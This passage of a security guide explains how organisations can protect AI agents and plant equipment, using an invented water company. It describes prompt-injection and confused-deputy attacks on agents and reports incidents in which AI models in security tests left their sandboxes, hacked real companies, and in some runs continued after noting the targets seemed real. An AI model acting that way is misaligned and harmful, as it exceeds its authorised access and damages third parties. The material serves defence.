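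These figures probably overstate CaMeL's effectiveness somewhat, because the attacks came from a benchmark and did not adapt to the defence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so most of the improvement came from two older models. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL. But Ma and colleagues, who did use adaptive attacks, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, although it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of their five models.

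It can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that the models' text output rose about 35-fold.

All the attacks that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched data about job applicants from a database and told a second agent to send a colleague a summary. A hidden instruction in the database ended up in the summary. Because the second agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. This happened even though each agent was using CaMeL correctly. The researchers fixed the problem by making agents pass outside data separately from instructions, which stopped every attack in the benchmark but reduced task completion by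 another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL is less effective against false information than against hidden commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data and contain no instruction for a filter to find. A Meta filter detected none of the 108 examples. CaMeL let 23.1 per cent of the attacks through with its normal policies and none with strict ones, which also track whether outside data influenced a decision indirectly. But complete policies are much harder to write for a real organisation than for a test.

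Other researchers who reran CaMeL had similar difficulties. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent became far less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies off and saw almost no successful attacks, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a benchmark contains. The rerun also showed that when the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool those instructions required. Planning cannot prevent outside text from directing the agent if the user has asked the agent to obey that text.

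These controls may also be hard to add to an existing product. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent for agents that run commands on a computer, and neither version clearly reduced attacks. The Progent version also cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. The results apply only to these adaptations, but a buyer should still ask for tests of the actual product rather than rely on figures for the original design.

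CaMeL's approach works well for updating delivery dates at the water company, because the steps are the same every time and programmers can write them in advance without a planning model. It works much less well for open-ended correspondence.

### Rules for combining capabilities

An organisation that can't build such a system can still avoid the most dangerous combinations of features. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, warned against combining three features in one agent, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft.

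In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three. It could read internal files, it accepted emails from strangers, and the software around it loaded web addresses. The water company's agent would have them too if it read suppliers' emails, looked up contracts and sent its own replies. The company could deny it access to the contracts, or have it draft replies for a clerk to send. Accepting mail only from known suppliers would help less, because a thief could break into a supplier's mailbox.

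Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, extends the idea. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison's rule covers only data theft. Meta's rule also covers an agent that makes a harmful change, such as replacing a supplier's bank details.

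An agent that meets Meta's rule can still be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and moves delivery dates, but sees no private data, has only two of the properties. A hostile email could make it postpone a chlorine delivery. The company therefore has to consider what each agent could do with the two properties it has, as it did when it rated the agent's actions.

David C favours another rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, if a supplier may only propose new dates for its own orders, the agent should be able to do only that while it reads the supplier's email. This would prevent one supplier from moving another's delivery. The company can check each tool by asking whether it would let the sender of the email use it directly.

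The company can divide the work to follow these rules without giving up the whole task. One process reads the email and returns only an order number and a date. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the sender and that the new date is no more than two days from the old one. A second process can read contracts, but it never receives the email. The division fails if the first process passes on a written summary, because a summary can carry the attacker's instructions, as it did in the job applicants' case. Notes saved in the agent's memory can also carry them into a later session, so the second process should not be able to read the first one's notes.

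## Limiting what the application can reach

Splitting the water company's agent in two works because ordinary software, not the model, decides what each process may access. The company can apply the same principle to the agent's account, keys, network connections and logs.

Many agents start with more access than anyone meant to give them. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls this ambient authority, because an agent inherits whatever keys, network routes and system rights exist where it runs. Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran each task ten times. In one task, the agent used a command line in four runs, although simple file tools would have been enough. In another, it read secrets from the machine's settings every time. Ten runs give only a rough rate, and the true figure behind the 40 per cent could be anywhere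 from 12 to 74 per cent. Still, the results show that an agent may well use access its task doesn't require.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how an attacker benefits from such access. In the scenario, the attacker takes over a minor tool. The agencies don't give further details, but the tool could be a currency converter, and the attacker could also be a supplier who sends the organisation invoices.

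The converter has no access to contracts or payments. When the procurement agent asks for an exchange rate, the converter returns the rate with an instruction to raise the price in the attacker's contract and approve the latest invoice. The agent follows the instruction. The contract system confirms that the caller is the procurement agent and that this agent may edit contracts. The finance system makes the same kind of check and releases the money.

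The converter could not have done any of this directly. It used the agent's privileges, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The two systems checked who was calling but not who the call was made for.

| What the logs show | What happened |
|---|---|
| Procurement agent requested an exchange rate: success | The converter added the attacker's instructions to its reply |
| Procurement agent changed the price in a contract: authorised | The attacker chose the new price |
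| Procurement agent approved an invoice: authorised | The attacker received the money |

Every log entry is accurate, so checking the log for forged entries won't reveal the attack. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss it, because changing contracts and approving invoices are the agent's normal work.

If each log entry also recorded which person or message started the job and where each value came from, a reviewer would see that a contract price had changed without a buyer asking for it. But this would only help after the theft. To prevent it, the organisation could let the agent propose payments but not approve them, and accept only a number from the converter.

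### Separate identities and narrow permissions

An agent with its own account and keys can have fewer rights than any employee, and the organisation can disable it without locking anybody out. The agencies also want agents and services to prove their identities to each other at every connection to prevent impersonation. An agent must not be able to change its own privileges. If it passes some of them to another agent, the grant should expire automatically and leave a record.

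The agencies give two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. At the water company, the agent's database account could read only order numbers, supplier names and delivery dates, and write only to the date field, so it would have no access to bank details.

Even an agent with narrow permissions can let users do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Goel describes a company-wide assistant with access to all source code. An employee who can't open a certain project can ask the assistant to fetch it. On-behalf-of access prevents this by limiting the agent to what the person asking could do directly.

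Limiting the agent to the clerk's rights gives less protection against instructions hidden in an email, because the agent reads them with the clerk's authority. The company should therefore give the agent only those of the clerk's rights that the task requires.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

One way to compare credentials is to multiply the time for which a stolen one works by the number of systems it opens.

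Exposure in system-hours = hours valid × number of systems

A key valid for a year on five systems gives 365 × 24 × 5 = 43,800 system-hours of access, while one valid for 15 minutes on one system gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 system-hours.

| Credential | Hours valid | Systems | System-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, five systems | 8,760 | 5 | 43,800 |
| The same key, cancelled 30 days after the theft | 720 | 5 | 3,600 |
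| One year, one system | 8,760 | 1 | 8,760 |
| 15 minutes, five systems | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 15 minutes, one system | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first figure is 175,200 times the last. The shorter life accounts for a factor of 35,040 and the smaller number of systems for a factor of only 5. The factor of 5 understates the value of narrow access because the formula counts every system equally, and losing control of the payment system is much worse than losing control of the staff calendar.

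Short-lived credentials mainly protect against someone using a key they find later in an old log, a backup or a public code repository. Fifteen minutes is still plenty of time for software that has its attack ready. The PaperCut campaign hit 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The ratio therefore does not mean that an attack is 175,200 times less likely.

Short-lived credentials also do little against an intruder who controls the agent's machine and can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. Over three days, that intruder could obtain 288 credentials in a row and have 72 system-hours of access. The service that issues the credentials must therefore be able to refuse an agent immediately, and the company should protect it as carefully as the systems those credentials unlock.

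### Checking every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent starts with broad access and uses a scheduling component from an outside supplier. An attacker later compromises the component, but the agent still relies on the earlier permission check and calls account-management functions that should require a new one. The attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents, because nothing separates them from the customer-support agent.

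The agencies recommend sending each request to a central service that decides whether to allow it. For the water company, that service could check that the order belongs to the supplier who sent the email, that the new date is within two days of the old one, and that the agent has made fewer than 20 changes that day. Without the daily limit, an attacker could do a lot of damage through small changes that each look acceptable.

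The agent can't work when the central service is down. The agencies recommend that systems stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, so the company needs clerks who can take over the work. A system that allows every request during an outage would give an attacker a reason to cause one.

### Network separation, outbound connections and logs

A database permission does not protect the rest of a flat network. The water company can put the agent in its own part of the network and let it connect only to the mail server, the supplier database and the model vendor. The firewall should block all other connections, including general internet access, which an attacker could use to send out stolen data.

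A permitted service may pass data on to destinations the application cannot reach directly. EchoLeak sent its data through an approved Microsoft service, and a mail server that accepts messages from the agent will deliver them anywhere. The assessor should check what each permitted service can reach. The water company's agent only needs to read one mailbox, so the mail server should reject any message it tries to send.

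The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs. In practice, the mail server, database and central checking service record what the agent does and send the entries to a separate machine. The agent's account can't access that machine, so an intruder who takes over the agent can't remove the evidence, and the agent can't carry out a request to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent may keep its own notes, but investigators shouldn't treat them as an independent record.

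### Hugging Face

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents in their security tests had reached other organisations' systems. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity while working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and use software flaws. The test machines had no direct internet access, but the agents reached the internet through the internal service that supplied the machines' software packages.

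Credentials were weak in two places. OpenAI's technical report says that many test machines shared one credential for the package service. Installing a package requires only read permission, but this credential also allowed writing, so agents that should have worked separately could leave files for one another. The agents also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with write permission. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of machines.

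Repairing the package service did not keep the agents off the internet, because the service was still connected to it. OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken control of the service. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credential from new test runs, closed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service, but on 8 July the agents reached the internet through it again. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI first blocked all outbound connections from the test machines, then removed the package service from that environment.

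OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network control around high-risk tests, and technical controls are meant to stop test programs from changing their own network limits. A flaw in one layer should then no longer be enough to let a test program reach outside the test environment.

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, but the main outside review was narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the Hugging Face break-in but not 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters and reached its cloud secrets.

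### The Anthropic evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had reached the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the environment. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

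| Model | What was weak | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target had poorly protected systems | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's scanner ran unknown packages where they could reach its credentials | Those credentials and more of the company's infrastructure |
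| An internal research model | A company's public debugging page displayed credentials | The company's internet-facing application |

The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The scanner was a security product meant to run software from strangers, so it should not have had access to any useful credentials. That access is another example of ambient authority.

The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 noted this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and dismissed it. The internal research model stopped, but only after it had compromised the application. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to compare the models. They do show that an organisation shouldn't use a model's judgement as its outer barrier. Nor should it rely on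 telling the model in the prompt that there is no internet access, because that doesn't block access.

In a different test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Checking that the connection was off would not have prevented this, because the access was intended. An agent that needs the internet should be restricted to a list of permitted addresses and actions.

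### The Gemini tests

Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. "Escaped" is misleading, because the connection out of the testing environment was open.

In a short statement for Google, Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model found public information, guessed credentials and entered websites that it treated as part of the test. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It gained access to protected systems in all three cases.

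Adkins said that the model stopped each time. Google told reporters that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Stopping probably limited the harm, but the model had already entered the systems, which a network rule would have prevented.

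Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, and traces that issue to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they thought was fictional, but it matched a little-known real domain. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, so the matching name can't explain all of them. Both accounts agree that the internet connection was open.

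Irregular also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real target lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have broken into it. If so, owners of weakly protected systems have more reason to worry, since an agent doesn't need unusual skill to break in.

These cases are poor evidence of how often an office agent would attack somebody, because the models had been told to break into computers and their developers had switched off the usual safeguards. OpenAI found in later tests that the software and instructions surrounding its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The water company's agent also has a much more benign task. But it could easily run in a system with the same weaknesses: a shared credential, a guessable password, or a connection that everyone thinks is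 closed.

### What tight limits cost

Limits also block useful work. Suppose that 3 per cent of the water company's 50,000 supplier emails a year ask for something outside the agent's permissions, such as opening a document on the supplier's website. Clerks would handle those 1,500 emails instead. At four minutes each and 40 euros an hour, this would take 100 hours and cost 4,000 euros a year. That is a tenth of the assumed loss from one diverted payment, so the limits are worth having if they prevent more than one such loss in ten years.

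The controls take more effort to set up and maintain. Goel notes that detailed access policies take a lot of work to write, and a mistake in one can create a vulnerability or break a legitimate task. Narrow tokens need software to issue and manage them. Goel rates isolation, by judgement rather than measurement, as high for security and moderate for the freedom it leaves the agent.

Isolation has drawbacks even for specialists. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused significant cost and delay to its research. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic.

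A cached service gives the agent limited web access through stored copies of pages, so the agent doesn't contact the websites itself. OpenAI now allows its high-risk tests only this kind of access, and only for specific work. The service must not pass on messages or changes. In May, some of OpenAI's agents used an existing web-access service to write to Hugging Face. If the water company's agent needs delivery timetables from a few suppliers' websites, a separate program can download those pages every night.

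Whenever the limits keep the agent from finishing a task, someone may want to widen its access. The company can review refused requests once a month, permit the ones that recur and look harmless, and give any temporary permission an end date. It should also remove permissions that the agent hasn't used.

A weakly protected organisation may not be able to introduce all these controls at once. It should start with an account with narrow permissions and a firewall rule that refuses unlisted connections, because most databases and firewalls already support them. Next, it can move the logs to another machine. Short-lived credentials and a central service that checks every call take more effort, so until they are in place, the agent should have no access to anything that could cause serious harm.

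### Old systems with shared accounts

Some old software can't support these limits. Suppose the water company's supplier database has only one account, which all the clerks share and which can change everything. If the agent gets the account's password, it can change bank details, and the database log will record its changes under the same name as the clerks' changes.

The company can put a broker between the agent and the database. The broker is a small program that holds the database password and never reveals it. The agent logs in to the broker with its own identity and can only ask it to look up an order or change an order's delivery date. The broker checks each request, records which agent made it and carries it out through the shared account. It can also enforce the two-day limit, which the old database can't do.

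The broker is itself a deputy with powerful privileges, so its designers must make it hard to trick into misusing them. It should contain no language model and accept only an order number and a date, not free text or database commands. The company must also change the shared password when it installs the broker and block direct connections from the agent's machine. Otherwise, an intruder who finds the old password in a script can bypass the broker.

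If the agent only needs to look things up, a read-only copy is simpler. Every night, a program exports order numbers, supplier names and delivery dates, but not bank details, to a separate database. The agent can read the copy but has no connection to the original. The export program should send the data out from the old system's side, so that the agent's part of the network never needs a route into that system.

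The copy will be slightly out of date. If the company has 2,000 open orders and 40 of them change during a day, up to 2 per cent of the copy is wrong by the evening. If the changes are spread over eight hours, copying the data every hour reduces the maximum to about five orders, or 0.25 per cent. Clerks can check the original before they act on an urgent delivery.

The agent can't change the old database through a copy, but it can list proposed dates for a clerk to enter. If the company can't build a broker or export a copy, it should keep the agent away from the old database and let the clerks continue to look up the orders.

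## Adding AI to industrial and other old equipment

The water company can put a broker in front of an old supplier database without much trouble, but its pumps are harder to protect. The computers that run them are operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. If the engineers want an AI application that predicts pump failures, it will need readings from machines that the company has tried to keep off the internet.

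### Why old equipment stays weak

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, usually controls pumps, valves and chemical dosers. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, says staff can't update these devices on demand because the manufacturer has to certify the fix, the plant may have to go offline, and sometimes no fix exists.

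*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, lists further obstacles. Equipment stays in service for decades, often runs continuously and keeps few logs. Many older devices use insecure protocols, and even a routine security scan can interrupt them. Probing every address on the network, which is sensible in an office, could therefore stop a pump. It is safer to record existing network traffic and test a spare controller on a bench.

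Logins are also hard to improve. An old controller may have one shared password, as the supplier database does, or none. Where stronger logins are possible, engineers have to make sure a forgotten password can't stop an operator from closing a valve in an emergency. Hospitals have similar problems with scanners and patient monitors, which staff can't restart while a patient depends on them.

Some operators leave the technology out. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had chosen not to add remote monitoring to his wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much money, time and expertise.

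### How an AI link opens a path

Many AI services run on a vendor's computers. The quickest way to install one is to give it a login to a plant's data server and open the firewall for it. That connection is always available, and anyone who steals the vendor's login can use it. If the data server can also send commands, the thief may be able to operate the plant's pumps.

The company may also buy such a link without noticing. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the most detailed advice on this subject, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. They advise owners to make vendors disclose AI features in the contract, ask whether the product can run without the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to switch those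 features off.

In July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to McLaughlin. They targeted devices that were open to the internet or still had their factory passwords. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, while the water tower supplied the town. In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, and disconnected them from the cellular network.

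The water company's managers could easily overlook a cellular modem, since its traffic doesn't pass through the office firewall. Before adding AI, they should ask every equipment supplier how it connects to the plant.

### AI at each level of the plant

Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe a plant. It arranges the plant's devices and networks in levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. The agencies sort established and potential uses of AI by these levels. The examples from the water company are invented.

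| Level | Equipment | AI use the agencies describe | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual readings | Vibration sensor on a pump |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Controller that starts and stops the pump |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one process | Early warnings of equipment faults | Operator's screen for the treatment line |
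| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators | Historian, a database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of plant and office data together | Maintenance orders and supplier emails |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models belong mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

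A wrong prediction at level 3 may waste an inspection, while the same error at level 1 could run a pump dry before anyone notices. Timing also matters more at the lower levels, because a controller can't wait for a slow answer from a distant server. Predicting failures doesn't require controlling anything, so the company can keep the failure predictor out of the lower levels.

### Sending data out without letting the AI in

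CISA and its partners prefer push-based designs. As with the nightly copy of the supplier database, the plant sends data out and the AI never logs in to fetch it. For the pump application, this could work as follows:

1. The sensors send their readings to the historian, as they did before.
2. A program inside the plant network selects the readings the model needs, such as vibration and temperature, and sends them out every ten minutes.
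3. The readings arrive in a staging buffer, a store between the plant and office networks that records every transfer.
4. The AI application collects the readings from the buffer and works on this copy.
5. The application recommends an action, such as replacing a bearing on pump 3 within two weeks.
6. An engineer checks the recommendation with a hand-held vibration meter. If it seems right, the repair goes through the plant's normal change management, in which staff record the reason, approve the work, plan how to reverse it and choose a suitable time.
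7. A technician carries out the repair. The AI application has no connection to the controllers.

An intruder who takes over the AI application gets a copy of the readings and can issue false recommendations, but can't use the application to send a command to a pump.

A firewall that permits only outbound connections still lets replies back in, and an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in the program that reads them. A one-way gateway removes this risk because its hardware carries data in only one direction. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from five US agencies, recommends such gateways for historian data where appropriate. But the sender can't receive confirmation that the data arrived, so the company has to check the copy for missing readings.

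When a vendor needs to connect to equipment to repair it, the company operating the equipment can open a connection for that job and close it afterwards. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, includes this practice, called just-in-time access, in its summary of the NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*.

False recommendations remain a serious risk. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, malicious software with core components from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery, and the engineers saw no sign that anything was wrong. A one-way gateway would not stop a corrupted AI application from misleading engineers in the same way, so the check in step 6 has to use a measurement that did not pass through the application.

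The design also doesn't suit every use in the agencies' table. For example, a model that balances loads at level 1 has to act inside the plant. The agencies permit this but urge caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting active control by AI when no person is involved, and using safety thresholds or other sensors to trigger human intervention.

### Why language models should not make safety decisions

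The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people and property. One such decision is whether to stop chlorine dosing when a sensor shows a dangerous level.

Their main reason is reliability. A language model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation, and an operator who believes it may run equipment in an unsafe state. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. They could turn most of it off, but the model might then give the same wrong answer every time.

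These models are also opaque, which makes their errors hard to correct and audits hard to pass. AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, or may respond too slowly. Prompt injection is another risk if the model reads maintenance notes or supplier documents.

The agencies base their warning on the known properties of language models and cite no failure rates from plants. Those properties are enough to justify the warning because conventional safety controls already exist. For example, a rule that closes a valve above a fixed pressure is easy to test and works the same way every time. A language model can still help an engineer search a manual, as long as the engineer checks the page before acting.

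### Falling back to conventional control

If AI helps run a plant, the plant needs a way to operate without it. The agencies tell owners to set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Suppose the water company later lets a small predictive model inside the plant adjust chlorine dosing. A conventional controller calculates the normal dose from the water flow, and the model may change that dose by at most 5 per cent. The controller ignores the model and returns to the normal dose in any of these cases:

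- the model has sent nothing for five minutes
- it asks for a change of more than 5 per cent
- a separate chlorine sensor gives a reading outside the safe range.

The controller must make these checks itself, because a faulty model may not detect its own fault. All three checks could miss gradual model drift, so the company also needs to compare the model's performance over longer periods.

Manual control can fail too. Help Net Security reports that an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The intruder had also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials. A manual fallback that uses the same controller and password as the automatic system may therefore be unavailable when staff need it, but a physical switch beside the pump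 would still work.

Staff also have to practise manual operation, particularly if they lose the skills while the AI does the work. Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that US pipeline rules require a rehearsed fallback to manual operation. The water company could run the treatment line for a few hours without the AI, time the changeover and compare it with how long its stored water would last. Braham's tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International, but a plant with an hour of storage would need a much faster fallback.

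### Why most alarms can be false

A vendor may advertise that its fault detector is 99 per cent accurate. Suppose the detector catches 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings. It examines 10,000 readings, of which only five show a fault.

True alarms = 5 × 0.99 = 4.95

False alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

Share of alarms that are real = 4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 99.95) = 0.047, or 4.7 per cent

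Operators would see about 105 alarms, about 100 of them false. The detector still classifies about 99 per cent of readings correctly, as the vendor said. But a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.95 per cent correctly, so overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the fraud model.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
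| None | 4.95 | 99.95 | 4.7% |
| Detects every fault | 5 | 99.95 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 4.95 | 10.0 | 33.1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 4.95 | 1.0 | 83.2% |
| 50 true faults instead of five | 49.5 | 99.5 | 33.2% |

Catching every fault barely helps, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy readings. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as long as the detector doesn't start missing faults.

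The company could require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. If that sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 83 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. In practice, the errors often share a cause. For example, starting a pump can disturb both its vibration and temperature readings.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the plant responds to them. If the 10,000 readings cover a month and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each alarm, the checks take 35 hours. At 40 euros an hour, that costs 1,400 euros a month, which may be acceptable for finding five faults. If every alarm automatically stopped a pump, the plant would have about 100 needless stoppages.

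The agencies warn that such errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true faults. The water company can do this by running the detector on last year's readings, for which it has repair records.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

The best-documented industrial case is from January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The security company Gambit later recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 files, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts.

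Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. While surveying the office network, Claude found a gateway that passed data between the plant and the offices and identified it as a valuable target, though the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. The gateway's web page required only a password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

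OpenAI confirmed part of this account. It told Infosecurity Magazine that somebody had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and that it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). The evidence for Claude's larger role comes from the recovered files.

Dragos's experts also estimate that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours, though nobody can observe the same attack without AI to compare. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but it did not exaggerate the threat. It said it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models provided no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

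In August 2026, the NSA and four other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The scripts resembled legitimate monitoring tools but could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies thought the attackers were exploring targets and developing their methods, and reported no disruption. The agencies don't explain in the advisory's technical section how they knew AI had generated the scripts.

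| Case | Evidence of AI use | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey utility, January 2026 | Recovered files, partly confirmed by OpenAI | None found |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Statement by five US agencies | None reported |
| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | None reported | A pump stopped in Braham |
| Israeli food producer, second quarter of 2026 | None reported | Destroyed compressors |

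AI use was reported in every case except those with physical damage. None of the attackers in the four cases entered through an AI application that the plant had installed. The danger of a badly designed AI link is therefore inferred from attacks on other exposed connections. The inference is strong because attackers can use any link that accepts their commands.

Cyberattacks with physical impact are still uncommon. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. They are uncommon partly because an attacker needs to understand the machinery as well as gain access to it. Help Net Security reports that the developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, left its function for opening a valve unwritten.

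AI may help attackers acquire this knowledge, and the plant's own data could help them more. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place lets an intruder plan a more targeted attack. The water company should therefore send the failure predictor only pump readings, not network diagrams, control programs or safety limits.

### Whether earlier warnings are worth the risk

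An early warning lets the company order parts and repair a pump before it breaks. Remote monitoring can also help where few people are available. Hammer describes electrical transformers that sample their own oil for gases that signal a coming failure. He also says remote connections let a crew of two run a plant that once needed six, but he gives no measurements for this, and the savings come from remote access in general.

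The agencies illustrate the case for AI with a fictional industrial generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of failures, 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. These figures are targets, so a vendor who quotes them has not shown that its product meets them.

AI could also help defend plants. McLaughlin reports that a project with Vanderbilt University, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to train AI agents to protect water systems from attackers in real time.

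The NSA (2025), in its summary of the December guidance, tells owners to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The fair comparison is with the best conventional method, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the failure predictor would prevent six breakdowns a year at 5,000 euros each, saving 30,000 euros. Checking its alarms would cost 16,800 euros a year, so it looks worthwhile before the vendor's fee. But if a simple vibration limit on each pump would already prevent four of those breakdowns, the AI would save only another 10,000 euros, less than the cost of checking its alarms.

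The company can find out with little effort by exporting a year of old readings and testing the predictor and the vibration limit on them. This needs no live connection to the plant.

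## Controlling systems that change after deployment

Suppose the failure predictor does well on last year's pump readings and the water company's engineers approve it. Their approval covers the version they tested. If the predictor keeps learning from new readings, by summer they may be relying on a rather different version that nobody decided to adopt.

### Four ways the running version departs from the tested one

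An adaptive system can change in four ways, shown here with invented examples.

| Change | What people tested | What runs later | Decision nobody made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | A fraud model trained on invoices up to January | A model retrained every month on newer invoices | Whether the new model still catches enough fraud |
| Agent writes to memory | An email agent with an empty memory | The same agent with 400 notes of its own | Whether those notes should guide its work |
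| Agent alters its tools or configuration | An agent with three tools and fixed instructions | An agent with a fourth tool and edited instructions | Whether to grant the new ability |
| Supplier updates the model | A product built on the vendor's spring model | The same product built on its autumn model | Whether to adopt the new model |

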